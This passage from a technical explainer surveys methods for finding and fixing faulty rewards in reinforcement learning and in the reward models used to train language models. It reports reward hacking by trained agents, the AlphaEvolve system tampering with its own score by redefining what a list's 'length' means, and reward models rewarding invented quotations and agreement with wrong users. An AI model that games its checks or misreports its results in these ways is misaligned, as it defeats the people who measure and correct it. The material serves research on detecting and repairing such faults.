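| A one-time bonus is too large | Often not. The step earns a lot and scores high | Yes, if a detour matters more than the goal |
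| The wrong outcome earns a reward | Often not | Only if the developer recognises what happened at the step |
| A harmful side effect has no penalty | No. The harm costs nothing and scores about zero | Yes, if the developer expected the harmful step to matter |
| Rewards are too small to learn from | No clear pattern, because the agent is weak | Possibly. Scores may be flat where the developer expected peaks |
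| No fault, only potential-based shaping | Yes, often | No, unless a time limit leaves some potential in the return |

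## How is the faulty part of the reward found and fixed?

An importance score points to a step in an episode, not to the line of code that contains the bug. Most reward functions add up several terms, such as a reward for progress and penalties for crashing and using fuel, and the score doesn't show which term is at fault. The papers on AIRS and RICE don't give a general method for getting from the step to the term, but we can assemble one from their two investigations and from mistakes made in other projects.

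### A procedure

1. Before computing any scores, write down which steps ought to matter and which ought not to. Almost any score looks reasonable once someone has thought of a story to explain it.
2. Compute the scores and test them on the episode in question. Random actions at the high-scoring steps should change the return more than random actions at steps picked by chance, and random actions at the low-scoring steps should change it very little.
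3. Return to the suspicious step, replace the action and let the policy finish. Do this several times, and record what happened in the task as well as the return.
4. Print what each term of the reward function paid at that step and the steps around it, next to the quantities the code used to compute it.
5. Form a hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong. "The agent is earning rewards for old progress" predicts that the rewards will continue after progress stops.
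6. Change one term.
7. Retrain with several random seeds under both the old and the new reward function.
8. Compare the agents by an outcome that the reward function doesn't define, such as the share of runs that succeed.
9. Watch the new agent for new exploits, and start again if it has found one.

Yu and colleagues did much of this on the network simulator, and because they tested their patches separately, they could tell which one helped.

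Retraining the agent only a few times saves time, but the results can be badly misleading. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested a system in which a language model writes a reward function, automatic checks look for faults and the model then revises it. When the researchers removed one of the checks and ran the system three times on KeyCorridor, a small maze with a locked door, average success fell from 71% to 18%. But that check could only take effect after more than 1,000 practice episodes, and these runs had only 500, so the drop must have come from chance differences in the reward functions and the training.

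The number of seeds a developer needs depends on the task. In the same study, the researchers trained agents on every combination of five reward functions and five seeds. In DoorKey, where an agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, the choice of reward function accounted for about 96% of the variation in success. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it accounted for about 7% of the variation in reward. These estimates are rough, but a developer would need many more runs to compare two reward functions for Hopper than for DoorKey.

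The last item on the list matters because a patch can create a new loophole. *Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to revise the reward for an agent that searches for diamonds in the video game Minecraft. The agent earned a reward for moving, so it moved back and forth. The language model changed the code to reward visiting new places. The agent then kept dying in lava, so the model added a penalty for keeping lava in view. This led the agent to stare up or down, where it couldn't see the lava but couldn't explore either. It learned to turn away from the lava and carry on searching only after a third patch restricted how far it could tilt its view.

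### Splitting the return by term

Printing the reward terms shows only what the agent received at one step, but a step often matters because of what follows. Reward decomposition addresses this by predicting a separate return for each term. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) used it to explain why an agent prefers one action to another.

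Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. If Q_c is the same prediction for term c alone, then

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q_n(s, a).

To explain why the agent prefers action a₁ to a₂, we subtract the predictions term by term:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂).

A positive difference is a reason for a₁ and a negative one is a reason for a₂. With ten or more terms, the full list is hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues pick out a minimal sufficient explanation, which has two parts:

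- MSX⁺ is the smallest set of positive differences that adds up to more than d, where d is the total size of all the negative differences.
- MSX⁻ shows why every member of MSX⁺ is needed. If v is the sum of MSX⁺ without its smallest member, MSX⁻ is the smallest set of negative differences whose sizes add up to more than v.

Suppose an agent stands between two doors that lock behind it. The left door leads to a treasure worth 1, two steps away. The right door leads to a treasure worth 10, ten steps away, with a 10% chance of slipping into a pit on the way and losing 5. The episode ends at either treasure, and rewards are not discounted. The designer meant to subtract 0.2 from the reward for each step but typed 2.

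| Term | Left | Right | Left − right | Left − right with the typo corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 1 | 10 | −9 | −9 |
| Pit | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Steps | −4 | −20 | +16 | +1.6 |
| Total | −3 | −10.5 | +7.5 | −6.9 |

The agent goes left. Here d is 9, and the step difference of 16 alone exceeds it, so MSX⁺ contains only the step cost. Removing it leaves v = 0, so MSX⁻ contains only the treasure. The agent is giving up the larger treasure to save steps, and the pit hardly matters. The right-hand route is eight steps longer, so a difference of 16 means a step cost of 2, ten times what the designer intended.

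An importance score for the same choice would be 7.5, the total difference. The developer could see from this score that the choice of door matters a lot, but not that the step cost is the reason.

The brute-force score is an average of such differences over the alternative actions, so we can split it by term in the same way. If the program records each term separately when it replays the episode, the developer gets the breakdown without training anything new.

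The example depends on the locked doors. If the agent could turn back after one step to the right, it would, because it would expect −5 from returning to the small treasure and −8.5 from carrying on. The predictions describe what this agent would do next, so both actions would lead to the treasure worth 1, and the comparison would no longer include the large treasure. The developer would still see the penalty of 2 per step, but not that the agent was giving up the large treasure to avoid it.

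### Getting the predictions right

The separate predictions must all describe the same policy. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture, trained each prediction as though the agent would then maximize that term alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested it in a gridworld with gold and treasure. The agent stopped just below a treasure and walked into a wall until time ran out. It predicted its gold reward as if it would go for the gold next, and its treasure reward as if it would go for the treasure. Walking into the wall therefore appeared to earn both rewards, whereas taking the treasure would end the episode.

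They avoided this by updating every prediction towards

r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺),

where r_c is what term c just paid, s′ is the next state and a⁺ is the action with the highest total there. They proved that this leads to the correct predictions if the agent stores them in a table and tries every action in every state often enough.

They then applied the method to Lunar Lander, a simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft. Near the landing pad, shaping rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad accounted for nearly all of the agent's preferences. The researchers had expected these preferences to come mostly from avoiding a crash.

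We can use their result to check whether the shaping is harmless. Potential-based shaping normally shifts the value of every action in a state equally, so the combined value of the shaping terms should be the same for each action. If it differs a lot between actions, either the shaping can change which policy is best or the predictions are wrong. Juozapaitis and colleagues don't say which was the case in Lunar Lander.

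All this requires code that outputs each reward term separately. In *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrites existing reward code in this form, and a simulation then shows how much each term will contribute to the reward and when. A developer who does this should check that the terms still add up to the original reward.

A simpler tally of rewards can be enough to find a problem. *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes a bot for a clone of Super Mario Bros. that simulates the next two seconds and reports which reward term will contribute the most reward. A user who disagrees with the bot can suggest a different action and goal, and the system trains a patch for similar situations in 5 to 30 seconds. Thirteen people with no expertise in reinforcement learning diagnosed and repaired the bot's behaviour. But these patches change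 the policy, so if the reward function is at fault, a bot trained from scratch on it could learn the same behaviour again.

### Comparing predictions with results

In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) extended the method to agents with continuous actions, such as setting an engine's thrust. They also compared the predicted return of each reward term with its actual return, which can reveal faults outside the reward function.

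In Lunar Lander, most of the predictions were accurate, but the one for the landing bonus went flat after touchdown while the actual discounted return kept rising. The simulator waits many steps before giving the bonus, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait, so the agent couldn't tell how soon the bonus would arrive. MacGlashan and colleagues added an observation that measures how long the craft has been still, and the typical prediction error over the last 25 steps fell from 5.61 to 1.05. As in the malware environment, the reward depended on something the agent couldn't observe, but here they changed the observations rather than the reward.

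The agent also sometimes predicted a positive return from the crash term, which can only be zero or negative. MacGlashan and colleagues capped the prediction at zero, which made it easier to interpret but didn't improve the agent. Juozapaitis and colleagues had found much larger errors of this kind in an agent trained with the hybrid reward architecture. They traced these errors to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights. It introduced small errors that grew as the agent learned from its own predictions. A prediction with an impossible sign therefore suggests a fault in the learning process, unless the reward code has the wrong sign.

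The remaining case did involve the reward. In a simulation of a two-legged robot crossing obstacles, the robot often stood still early in training. It fell much more often than it walked, so it learned to avoid the penalty for falling before it learned that walking earned reward. MacGlashan and colleagues reduced the penalty's weight to 0.01, then gradually raised it to its original value of 1. Over ten trials, the robots made more progress early in training. The final reward function was almost the same as before, so the problem was how the penalty affected learning, not the behaviour it ultimately favoured.

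They identified the dominant penalty with a measure they call influence. For term i, it is

I_i = λ‖∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ‖,

where ∇ is the slope of the predicted return as the action changes, Q₋ᵢ is the prediction without term i, and λ is a constant. Since Q − Q₋ᵢ is just the term's own prediction times its weight w_i, this simplifies to

I_i = λ‖w_i∇Q_i‖.

Influence therefore measures how steeply a term's prediction changes with the action. A term that adds 1,000 to the reward whatever the agent does has no influence. To compare terms, MacGlashan and colleagues divide each term's influence by the total for all terms.

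The measure is meant to approximate how far the best action would move if the term were removed, but the two can differ considerably. Suppose one term peaks at a thrust of 1 and another at −1. Each falls with the square of the distance from its peak, and the second has ten times the weight. The total reward is then highest at a thrust of about −0.82. Removing the lighter term would move the best action by 0.18, and removing the heavier one would move it by 1.82. But the slopes of the two terms at −0.82 are equal and opposite, so the measure gives both terms the same influence.

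The extra predictions also slow down training. In the walking task, the standard algorithm completed 174 training steps per second, compared with 26 for the version of value decomposition that performed best overall. Nor can the method show what would happen after a repair. A developer can recalculate the total with new weights, but the predictions still describe the old policy, and a retrained agent may behave differently.

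### Handing the loop to a language model

In a survey cited in *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error. Eureka gives this job to a language model, which reads the environment's code and a description of the task and writes 16 reward functions. The system trains an agent on each one, selects the best by a separate measure of success and asks the model for 16 new versions. It does this for five rounds.

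The model also receives the value of each reward term at several points during training, because a success score alone doesn't show what to change. Eureka's reward functions outperformed those written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. *RF-Agent* (2026) describes a later system that feeds back similar statistics and episode lengths. The system uses separate prompts for changing the form of a reward function and for adjusting its weights.

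These statistics don't show what the agent did. In an example from *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot is supposed to walk up to a package and push it gently to a target, but a reward function written by Eureka taught it to throw the package there. The statistics can look much the same whether the robot pushes the package or throws it.

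The Reward Design Agent (RDA) system uses a model that interprets both images and text. The model divides the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward functions with terms for each subtask. After training an agent on each function, the system gives the model images from the agent's runs and the value of every reward term at each step. The model scores each subtask as a success, partial success or failure and explains why. The system keeps the reward function with the highest average score, and the model revises it to correct the main failures.

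In one round of the package task, the robot leaned its chest on the box instead of using its hands. The model detected this in the images and cited a hand-contact term of only 0.14 at step 35. It attributed the behavior to the reward for moving the box forward outweighing the one for hand contact. The revised code gave either reward only when both hands were touching the box.

The robot had already learned to deliver the package every time, but its alignment score, a rating from 0 to 1 of how well it followed the instruction, was only 0.30. Further revisions raised this to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human-written reward. These are the average results on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks:

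| Reward function | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Human-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

RDA's advantage is mainly in how the humanoid robots carry out their tasks, since Eureka's succeed slightly more often.

Lee and colleagues also added RDA's features to Eureka one at a time, testing them on the package task and a task in which a robot plugs in a charger. Letting each round start from the best agent so far raised alignment from 0.31 to 0.35, and adding the analysis of the images then raised it to 0.82. The full system scored 0.46 with one candidate reward function per round and 0.84 with eight, so its success depends on search as well as diagnosis.

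### Is the feedback an explanation?

Eureka's statistics only summarise training, but RDA's reports explain particular runs by describing what the robot did wrong, at which steps and for what likely reason. Brute force computes an importance score by replacing an action and checking whether the outcome changes. RDA doesn't run this experiment on the action at step 35, so its claim that one reward overshadowed another is still a hypothesis.

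The next round of training tests that hypothesis only loosely. RDA's prompt asks for a single modification, but the revision in the package example changed two reward terms, and the system trains with several revisions at once. This is a reasonable way to search for a better reward function, but a developer who wanted to know which term was at fault would have to test the changes separately.

Importance scores might improve the reports by helping to choose which images to show the model. Lee and colleagues list the amount of material the model can take in at once as one of RDA's limitations.

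A model may also benefit more from general advice about reward bugs than from a diagnosis of the particular run. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* compared three kinds of feedback. The first gave only the success rate and average reward. The second added a standard list of common faults, such as rewarding every step so generously that the agent ignores the goal. The third also added warnings triggered by the agent's results.

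| Feedback to the model | DoorKey success | KeyCorridor success |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Numbers and a list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Numbers, list and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The list accounts for most of the improvement, and the further gain from the warnings could be due to chance. In another experiment, the researchers gave three language models the list from the start and measured how much revision then helped on each of the two tasks. Average success rose in five of the six cases and fell in the other, but none of these changes was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

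### When the success measure is wrong

An automated system needs a measure of whether a new reward function is better than the old one. If that measure omits something the designer wants, the system can select a bad reward function, just as an agent can exploit a reward function with a similar omission. Eureka's measure for the package task checked whether the package had arrived, so throwing it counted as a success.

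A bad measure can also lead the model to remove code that works. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, the system warned of reward hacking whenever the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%. This rule makes sense for a task like finding a key and opening a door. But a running robot has no finish line, so the software recorded a success rate of zero even when the robot was earning rewards of around 2,000. The system gave the warning every time, and the model responded by deleting useful parts of the reward.

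On Hopper, agents trained with these revisions scored 525, while agents trained with the original reward for the same total number of episodes scored 882. The researchers replaced the success check with one that looked for falling or stagnant returns. This stopped the false alarms, but the new agents scored only 472, although they had less training than the agents that scored 882.

A language model that writes code can also tamper with how its score is measured. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports on people using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their score. One user found that it had created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant. Before each search, a separate AI agent checked the project for common loopholes. It caught many, but new ones still often appeared during the search.

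Using a model as the judge avoids having to define success in code, but the model can be wrong. GPT-4.1 produced RDA's alignment scores from videos of the trained robots. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested the same model's judgement of agents in a racing game. Given only videos, it agreed with human experts about which of two agents was better 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Given driving data as well, it agreed 74% of the time, close to the 79% agreement among the experts. It may be easier to tell pushing from throwing than to judge a racing driver, but RDA's alignment scores would be more convincing if people had checked them.

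The racing study also measured how much human feedback helps. The task was to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship, which is hard to express as a formula. A language model wrote the reward functions, GPT-4.1 picked the best agent in each of four rounds, and one of the researchers commented on that agent's driving. All ten runs of this system produced an agent that stayed within set limits on collisions and time off the track. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of ten runs did.

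## What changes when the reward is learned from people?

When Cheng and colleagues grew suspicious of the malware reward, they could read its formula in the code. A learned reward has no such formula and is usually a neural network, which is as hard to read as an agent's policy. A developer can still compute importance scores for an agent trained on this reward. But once the scores point to a suspicious step, the developer has to find out why the network gave that step its reward, which requires an explanation of the reward itself.

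When developers can't write a goal down, as with considerate driving or a helpful answer, they learn the reward from people. People can demonstrate the behavior or pick the better of two attempts.

### Fitting a reward to people's choices

Suppose people compare two runs, A and B. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that their choice depends on the difference between the two rewards:

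P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[R(A) − R(B)])).

If the network gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, this predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

The choices never determine the reward completely. Adding 5 to both rewards leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the new rewards fit the choices equally well. This ambiguity is harmless. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that when a language model answers a single prompt, adding a constant to the reward of every possible answer is the same as potential-based shaping.

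Features that always appear together cause more trouble. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from a driver who stops for people walking dogs. Suppose every pedestrian in the data has a dog and every dog is with its owner. The learned reward could subtract 10 for failing to stop for a person and nothing for a dog, or the reverse, or 5 for each. All three rewards subtract 10 for the pair, so they fit the data equally well. But for a dog alone, they subtract 0, 10 and 5 respectively.

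More data from the same streets won't help. In experiments by Mahmud and colleagues, a simple linear reward stopped improving after 128 example runs and a neural network after 1,024, because the extra runs contained no new kinds of situations.

### What a learned reward had latched on to

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied explanation methods for neural networks to learned rewards, which they believed nobody had done before. They examined the reward instead of the trained agent because a goal may be much simpler than the behaviour that achieves it, and because a failing agent's behaviour doesn't show whether the reward or the training was at fault.

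They made the learning problem easy by training their networks on the correct rewards, recorded while an expert agent played, rather than on people's choices. They then drew saliency maps, which show how strongly the predicted reward responds to a small change in each pixel.

In their first test, an agent had to reach a goal block in one of two corners of a grid. The network received a picture of the grid before each move and another after it. The correct reward was 1 if the agent had just covered the goal and 0 otherwise, and the environment's code computed it by finding the goal in the first picture. But the saliency map showed that the network depended almost entirely on the second picture. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it simply output 1 whenever no goal was visible there. That rule works on the training data because the agent hides the goal by standing on it.

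To test the guess, they fed the network hand-edited pictures. With no goal in the picture, the network gave a reward of about 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With a goal in each corner and the agent covering one of them, it gave about 0 instead of 1. With many goals, it gave a large negative number.

So the network had learned the wrong rule. Yet an agent that Michaud and colleagues trained with this network, on a grid with two goals, did about as well as one trained on the correct reward. The network gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less for everything else, so reaching a goal was still the best move. The rule would fail badly on a grid with an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

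The researchers found something similar in the Atari game Seaquest, where the learned reward depended mainly on the score display. The network could predict a reward by detecting a change in the digits. In Breakout it relied on the ball instead, because that game updates its score one step too late to be useful. When the researchers hid the score, the predictions for Seaquest became much noisier, while those for Breakout stayed correct. The table gives the true returns of agents trained with and without the score on screen. Every learned reward came from pictures that included the score.

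| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The Seaquest agent fell less far short of an agent trained on the true reward than the Breakout agent did, even though the saliency maps suggested that hiding the score would ruin the learned reward for Seaquest and leave Breakout's unaffected. These are single figures without error bars, so the exact shares mean little, but they give no sign that the maps predicted how well an agent would do. Breakout's predictions were correct on the recorded games, yet the agent trained on them earned well under half the true-reward agent's return. One likely reason is that the network had learned from an expert's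 games, while an agent in training gets into situations that an expert avoids.

Michaud and colleagues doubted that methods made for policies carry over to rewards, because a saliency map gives every change in the output equal weight and so raises many false alarms. Multiplying all rewards by 100 changes every output a great deal but leaves the best policy the same. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states might barely change the outputs, yet it would still send the agent to the wrong place.

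### Correcting a reward by correcting its explanation

Mahmud and colleagues used explanations to repair a reward as well as to inspect it. Their method starts with runs that people have ranked, and with a set of test states taken from those runs. It then works as follows:

1. The program calculates how plausible each possible reward function is, given the rankings, and picks the most plausible.
2. For each test state, it reports the reward and how much each feature contributed. For a dog with its owner, it might report a large contribution from the person and almost none from the dog.
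3. A tester approves or rejects the explanation.
4. After a rejection, the tester can supply the right contributions. If that is too hard, the program shows an explanation from another plausible reward function, and the tester says which of the two is closer to the right reasoning.
5. The program rules out reward functions whose explanations conflict with the tester's answers, recalculates and repeats the tests until one reward function passes them all.

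When the reward is a neural network, step 5 takes too much computation to carry out exactly. The program instead retrains the network with an extra penalty for explanations that differ from those the tester preferred.

The tester has to know that dogs should count, but doesn't have to think of a dog crossing the road alone. The test can use an ordinary state from the data, where all the candidate rewards give the right number, and the explanation shows which ones do so for the wrong reason. As in the network simulator, the bug shows up as a mismatch with expectations, but here the mismatch is in a feature of one state instead of a step in an episode.

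Mahmud and colleagues proved that, for a linear reward, each comparison between two random explanations halves the set of remaining reward functions on average, so seven comparisons should remove about 99% of them. Real explanations aren't random, and accuracy in the experiments levelled off only after 64 answers for linear rewards and 256 for neural networks.

They tested the method on five small tasks in which the training data contained misleading coincidences. In one, roads with a good phone signal also had a bad accident record. The table shows the average true reward an agent earned in new situations. The two middle columns show results from comparisons between explanations, one using gradients and the other saliency maps. A gradient shows whether a feature raises or lowers the reward, while a saliency map, as they define it, shows only the size of the effect.

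| Task | No explanations | Gradients | Saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Gradients brought the agent close to the best possible result in four tasks and partway there in the fifth. In DogWalk, saliency maps did much worse than no explanations. The maps showed that dogs matter but not whether the car should stop for them, so a reward function with the wrong sign could pass every test.

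Mahmud and colleagues report no human testers. They averaged their results over 60 repetitions with 64 or 256 answers each, so the answers presumably came from a program that knew the true reward. Their results therefore show how well the loop works when the tester makes no mistakes. A person might tire long before the 256th comparison, or misjudge how much a feature should count. The method also needs named features, such as "dog" and "pothole".

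### Pairing a run with an alternative

People may find it easier to judge behaviour than lists of features. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) explain a reward by showing part of a run next to an alternative that starts from the same state, with the average reward for each. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, a viewer might conclude that the reward function penalises swerving.

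There are countless alternatives to any run, so Wehner and colleagues score each pair on six criteria adapted from earlier research on explanations:

- **Validity:** the two parts receive very different rewards.
- **Proximity:** they are otherwise similar.
- **Diversity:** the pair differs from those the viewer has already seen.
- **State importance:** it starts at a point where the policy strongly favours some actions over others.
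- **Realisticness:** an agent trained on this reward might plausibly behave like the alternative. The measure is how much more reward the alternative earns than the original.
- **Sparsity:** both parts are short.

A weighted sum of the six gives the pair's quality. To find a good pair, the program adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. It builds a tree of possible continuations from each state of the original run. In each trial, it follows a promising branch, adds a new action, completes the alternative with random actions and calculates the quality of the resulting pair. It uses that quality to update its estimates for the actions that led there. After ten trials, it commits to the action with the highest estimate and moves on to the next action. Stopping is always an option, and the program skips actions that the policy would almost never take.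 It keeps the best pair from all the starting states.

The search took about 15 seconds per explanation. A simpler method, which departs from the run for three actions and then follows the policy again, took 5.5 seconds and found slightly worse pairs.

Wehner and colleagues ran the test in a gridworld where an agent rescues people from a burning building. They learned a reward from 1,000 expert runs and generated 1,000 pairs to explain it. In place of a human viewer, they trained a small neural network on 800 pairs, each described by 46 hand-made features such as the average distance from an object. They then tested how well the network predicted the rewards of runs it hadn't seen. It did best when trained on pairs from the tree search and much worse when trained on random ones. Of the criteria, validity helped it most.

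Even so, the correlation between the network's predictions and the actual rewards was no higher than 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variation in the rewards. Wehner and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including too few examples and a noisy reward that often differed between similar situations. A person would learn differently than the network did. Short explanations hardly helped the network, for instance, but people can follow only a few differences at once.

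The test also measures only whether the explanations convey what the reward function does. A viewer could learn to predict its rewards perfectly without noticing that they are wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (Wehner, 2023) describes the intended use as a cycle in which people look at the explanations, spot rewards they disagree with, and provide new demonstrations or feedback to correct them. The 2024 paper leaves a study with real users to future work.

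### What counts as a mismatch in a language model's reward?

The reward models used to train language models have the same problem with text. Such a model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model then learns to write responses that score highly.

The whole response earns one reward, so there are no rewards for separate steps to compare with importance scores. The developer therefore can't check directly for a score–reward mismatch and has to rely on expectations instead. A trait is a warning sign if it raises a response's reward when people wouldn't want it to, or lowers the reward of a response they would want.

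Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, make this precise. They have a language model rewrite a response in two versions that differ, as far as possible, only in one trait A. Let R(A) be the average gain in reward from adding the trait, and J(A) the share of pairs in which a judge picks the version that has it. The trait is a bias if

R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5.

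The expectation comes from a judge, which here was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers also checked the results by hand and dropped traits that people wouldn't find undesirable. Using a language model as the judge is much cheaper than asking people about every pair, but it can miss biases that the judge shares with the reward model. If both favor flattery to the same degree, the definition won't count flattery as a bias.

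Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoid this problem by using questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and general knowledge. A reward model should never score a wrong answer above a right one just because of the wording. The drawback is that people also use language models for advice, essays and other tasks without known answers.

Known answers also help when a trait is good in some cases and bad in others. A response should agree with a user who is right and disagree with one who is wrong, so a general rule about agreement can't serve as the expectation.

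### Triple spaces, false quotations and hedging

Wang and colleagues searched for biases in Skywork-V2-8B, which then led RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models. They used a language model to suggest traits that might explain why responses scored differently, and then to produce variations on the most promising traits. The search covered 20 topics and ended with 17 candidate biases, of which 10 held up on new prompts.

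The strangest finding was that triple spaces between words could raise the score, which a developer would probably not think to check. The search had started from a response with a typing error, but typing errors and repeated words turned out to lower the score. On questions about politics, triple spaces added 0.41 on average, although the judge chose the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

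More worryingly, the search suggested that on questions about events that never happened, the reward model gave higher scores to responses with a made-up quotation from an official. Wang and colleagues then tested invented details in general and found that they raised the score by 2.52, although the judge chose the responses containing them only 16% of the time.

Some preferences appeared only on certain topics. The same model gave higher scores to lists in how-to guides, but not across a broad mixture of prompts. A developer who tests the model only on the mixture could miss a strong bias on one topic.

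Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for known biases. When they put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy in choosing them over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. They also tested whether the models favored answers that agreed with the user, using only questions that each model got right when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases.

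Their results on length show how an earlier repair can overcorrect. The oldest of the five scored long-winded answers higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to prevent this, penalised length so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

In these studies, the researchers or a language model suggest a trait and then test it with edited responses. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) used a fixed list of broad traits and left debugging to later work. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a language model to propose traits for any pair of responses. A trait passes their test if adding it to the lower-scoring response raises that response's score and removing it from the higher-scoring response lowers that response's score.

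For one reward model, 48% of the trained explainer's proposals passed both halves of the test, compared with 36% for GPT-4o without special training and 21% for the fixed list. More than half of the trained explainer's proposals still failed, including many that must have sounded plausible, so a developer should test even a plausible explanation before acting on it.

Another approach is to examine the reward model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder breaks this activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The hope is that people can recognise what each feature represents. *SteerRM* (2026) uses one to compare responses written in different formats, find features that respond to formatting, and suppress them. *SAFER* (2025) identifies features related to safety and tests them by corrupting and cleaning up preference data.

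The labels on such features can mislead. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes features that separated high-reward from low-reward reasoning very well, but most of the difference was whether the solution was finished. 99% of the high-reward solutions had a final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. A reader discussing an early study, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, questioned whether the method was any better than simply looking at what the model scores highly.

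### Where is the fault, if not in the code?

A learned reward may pick up a bias from its training examples. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for shortcuts in the preference data of RewardBench 2, without using a reward model. Among the safety questions, an apologetic refusal predicted the label every time it appeared. In mathematics, a teacher-like opening predicted the label better than correctness did. In another part of the benchmark, the best predictors were mostly length and formatting.

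If the training data contain the same patterns, a reward model that uses these shortcuts has fitted its data correctly, and the developer needs to change the data. The finding also makes RewardBench 2 a weaker check on repairs, because some of a reward model's score on it can come from the biases a repair is meant to remove.

He and colleagues repaired the reward model by changing its training data. From explanations of 50 response pairs, they identified six suspect traits, including padding, grand-sounding language and repeating the user's own details back to them. GPT-5.5 helped decide which traits were suspect, so part of the expectation again came from a language model. They then took pairs that people had already judged, added a suspect trait to the worse response and retrained the reward model to keep scoring that response lower.

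The retrained models did better on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial tricks can fool a reward model. He and colleagues also retrained each model on the same amount of ordinary preference data:

| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork 1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary data accounted for 60% to 70% of the improvement here, so most of it did not come from the explanations. The targeted data made more of a difference on a second test of bias, where ordinary data produced only about a third of the gain for FsfairX and a fifth for RM-Mistral-7B. Flattery was harder to fix. Scores on that part of RewardHackBench rose by about 4 points for FsfairX and 1 for RM-Mistral-7B, but fell by 2 for Skywork.

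Fein and colleagues changed the reward model's internal activity and left its training alone. They recorded the activity for long correct answers and for short correct answers to the same questions, and subtracted one average from the other. This gives a direction p that represents length. They then removed that direction from the activity h for every new response:

h_new = h − (p · h)p.

In the oldest model, the correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The same method reduced the penalty for hedging, but it failed on agreement because removing the agreement direction couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or doing other damage.

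### Do the repairs hold?

In the malware and network cases, the researchers retrained an agent on the repaired reward and counted its successes. Neither of these repairs has been tested by retraining a language model in this way. He and colleagues scored the reward model on benchmarks. Fein and colleagues went further and used their repaired reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to each maths question. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

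Lamparth and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Fein's, show why retraining is necessary. They trained a small language model on a good reward model with a penalty for length:

new reward = old reward − λ × (number of tokens) / 100,

where a token is a word or part of a word. As they raised λ from 0 to 8, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as they intended. But the language model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training had left both of these where they started.

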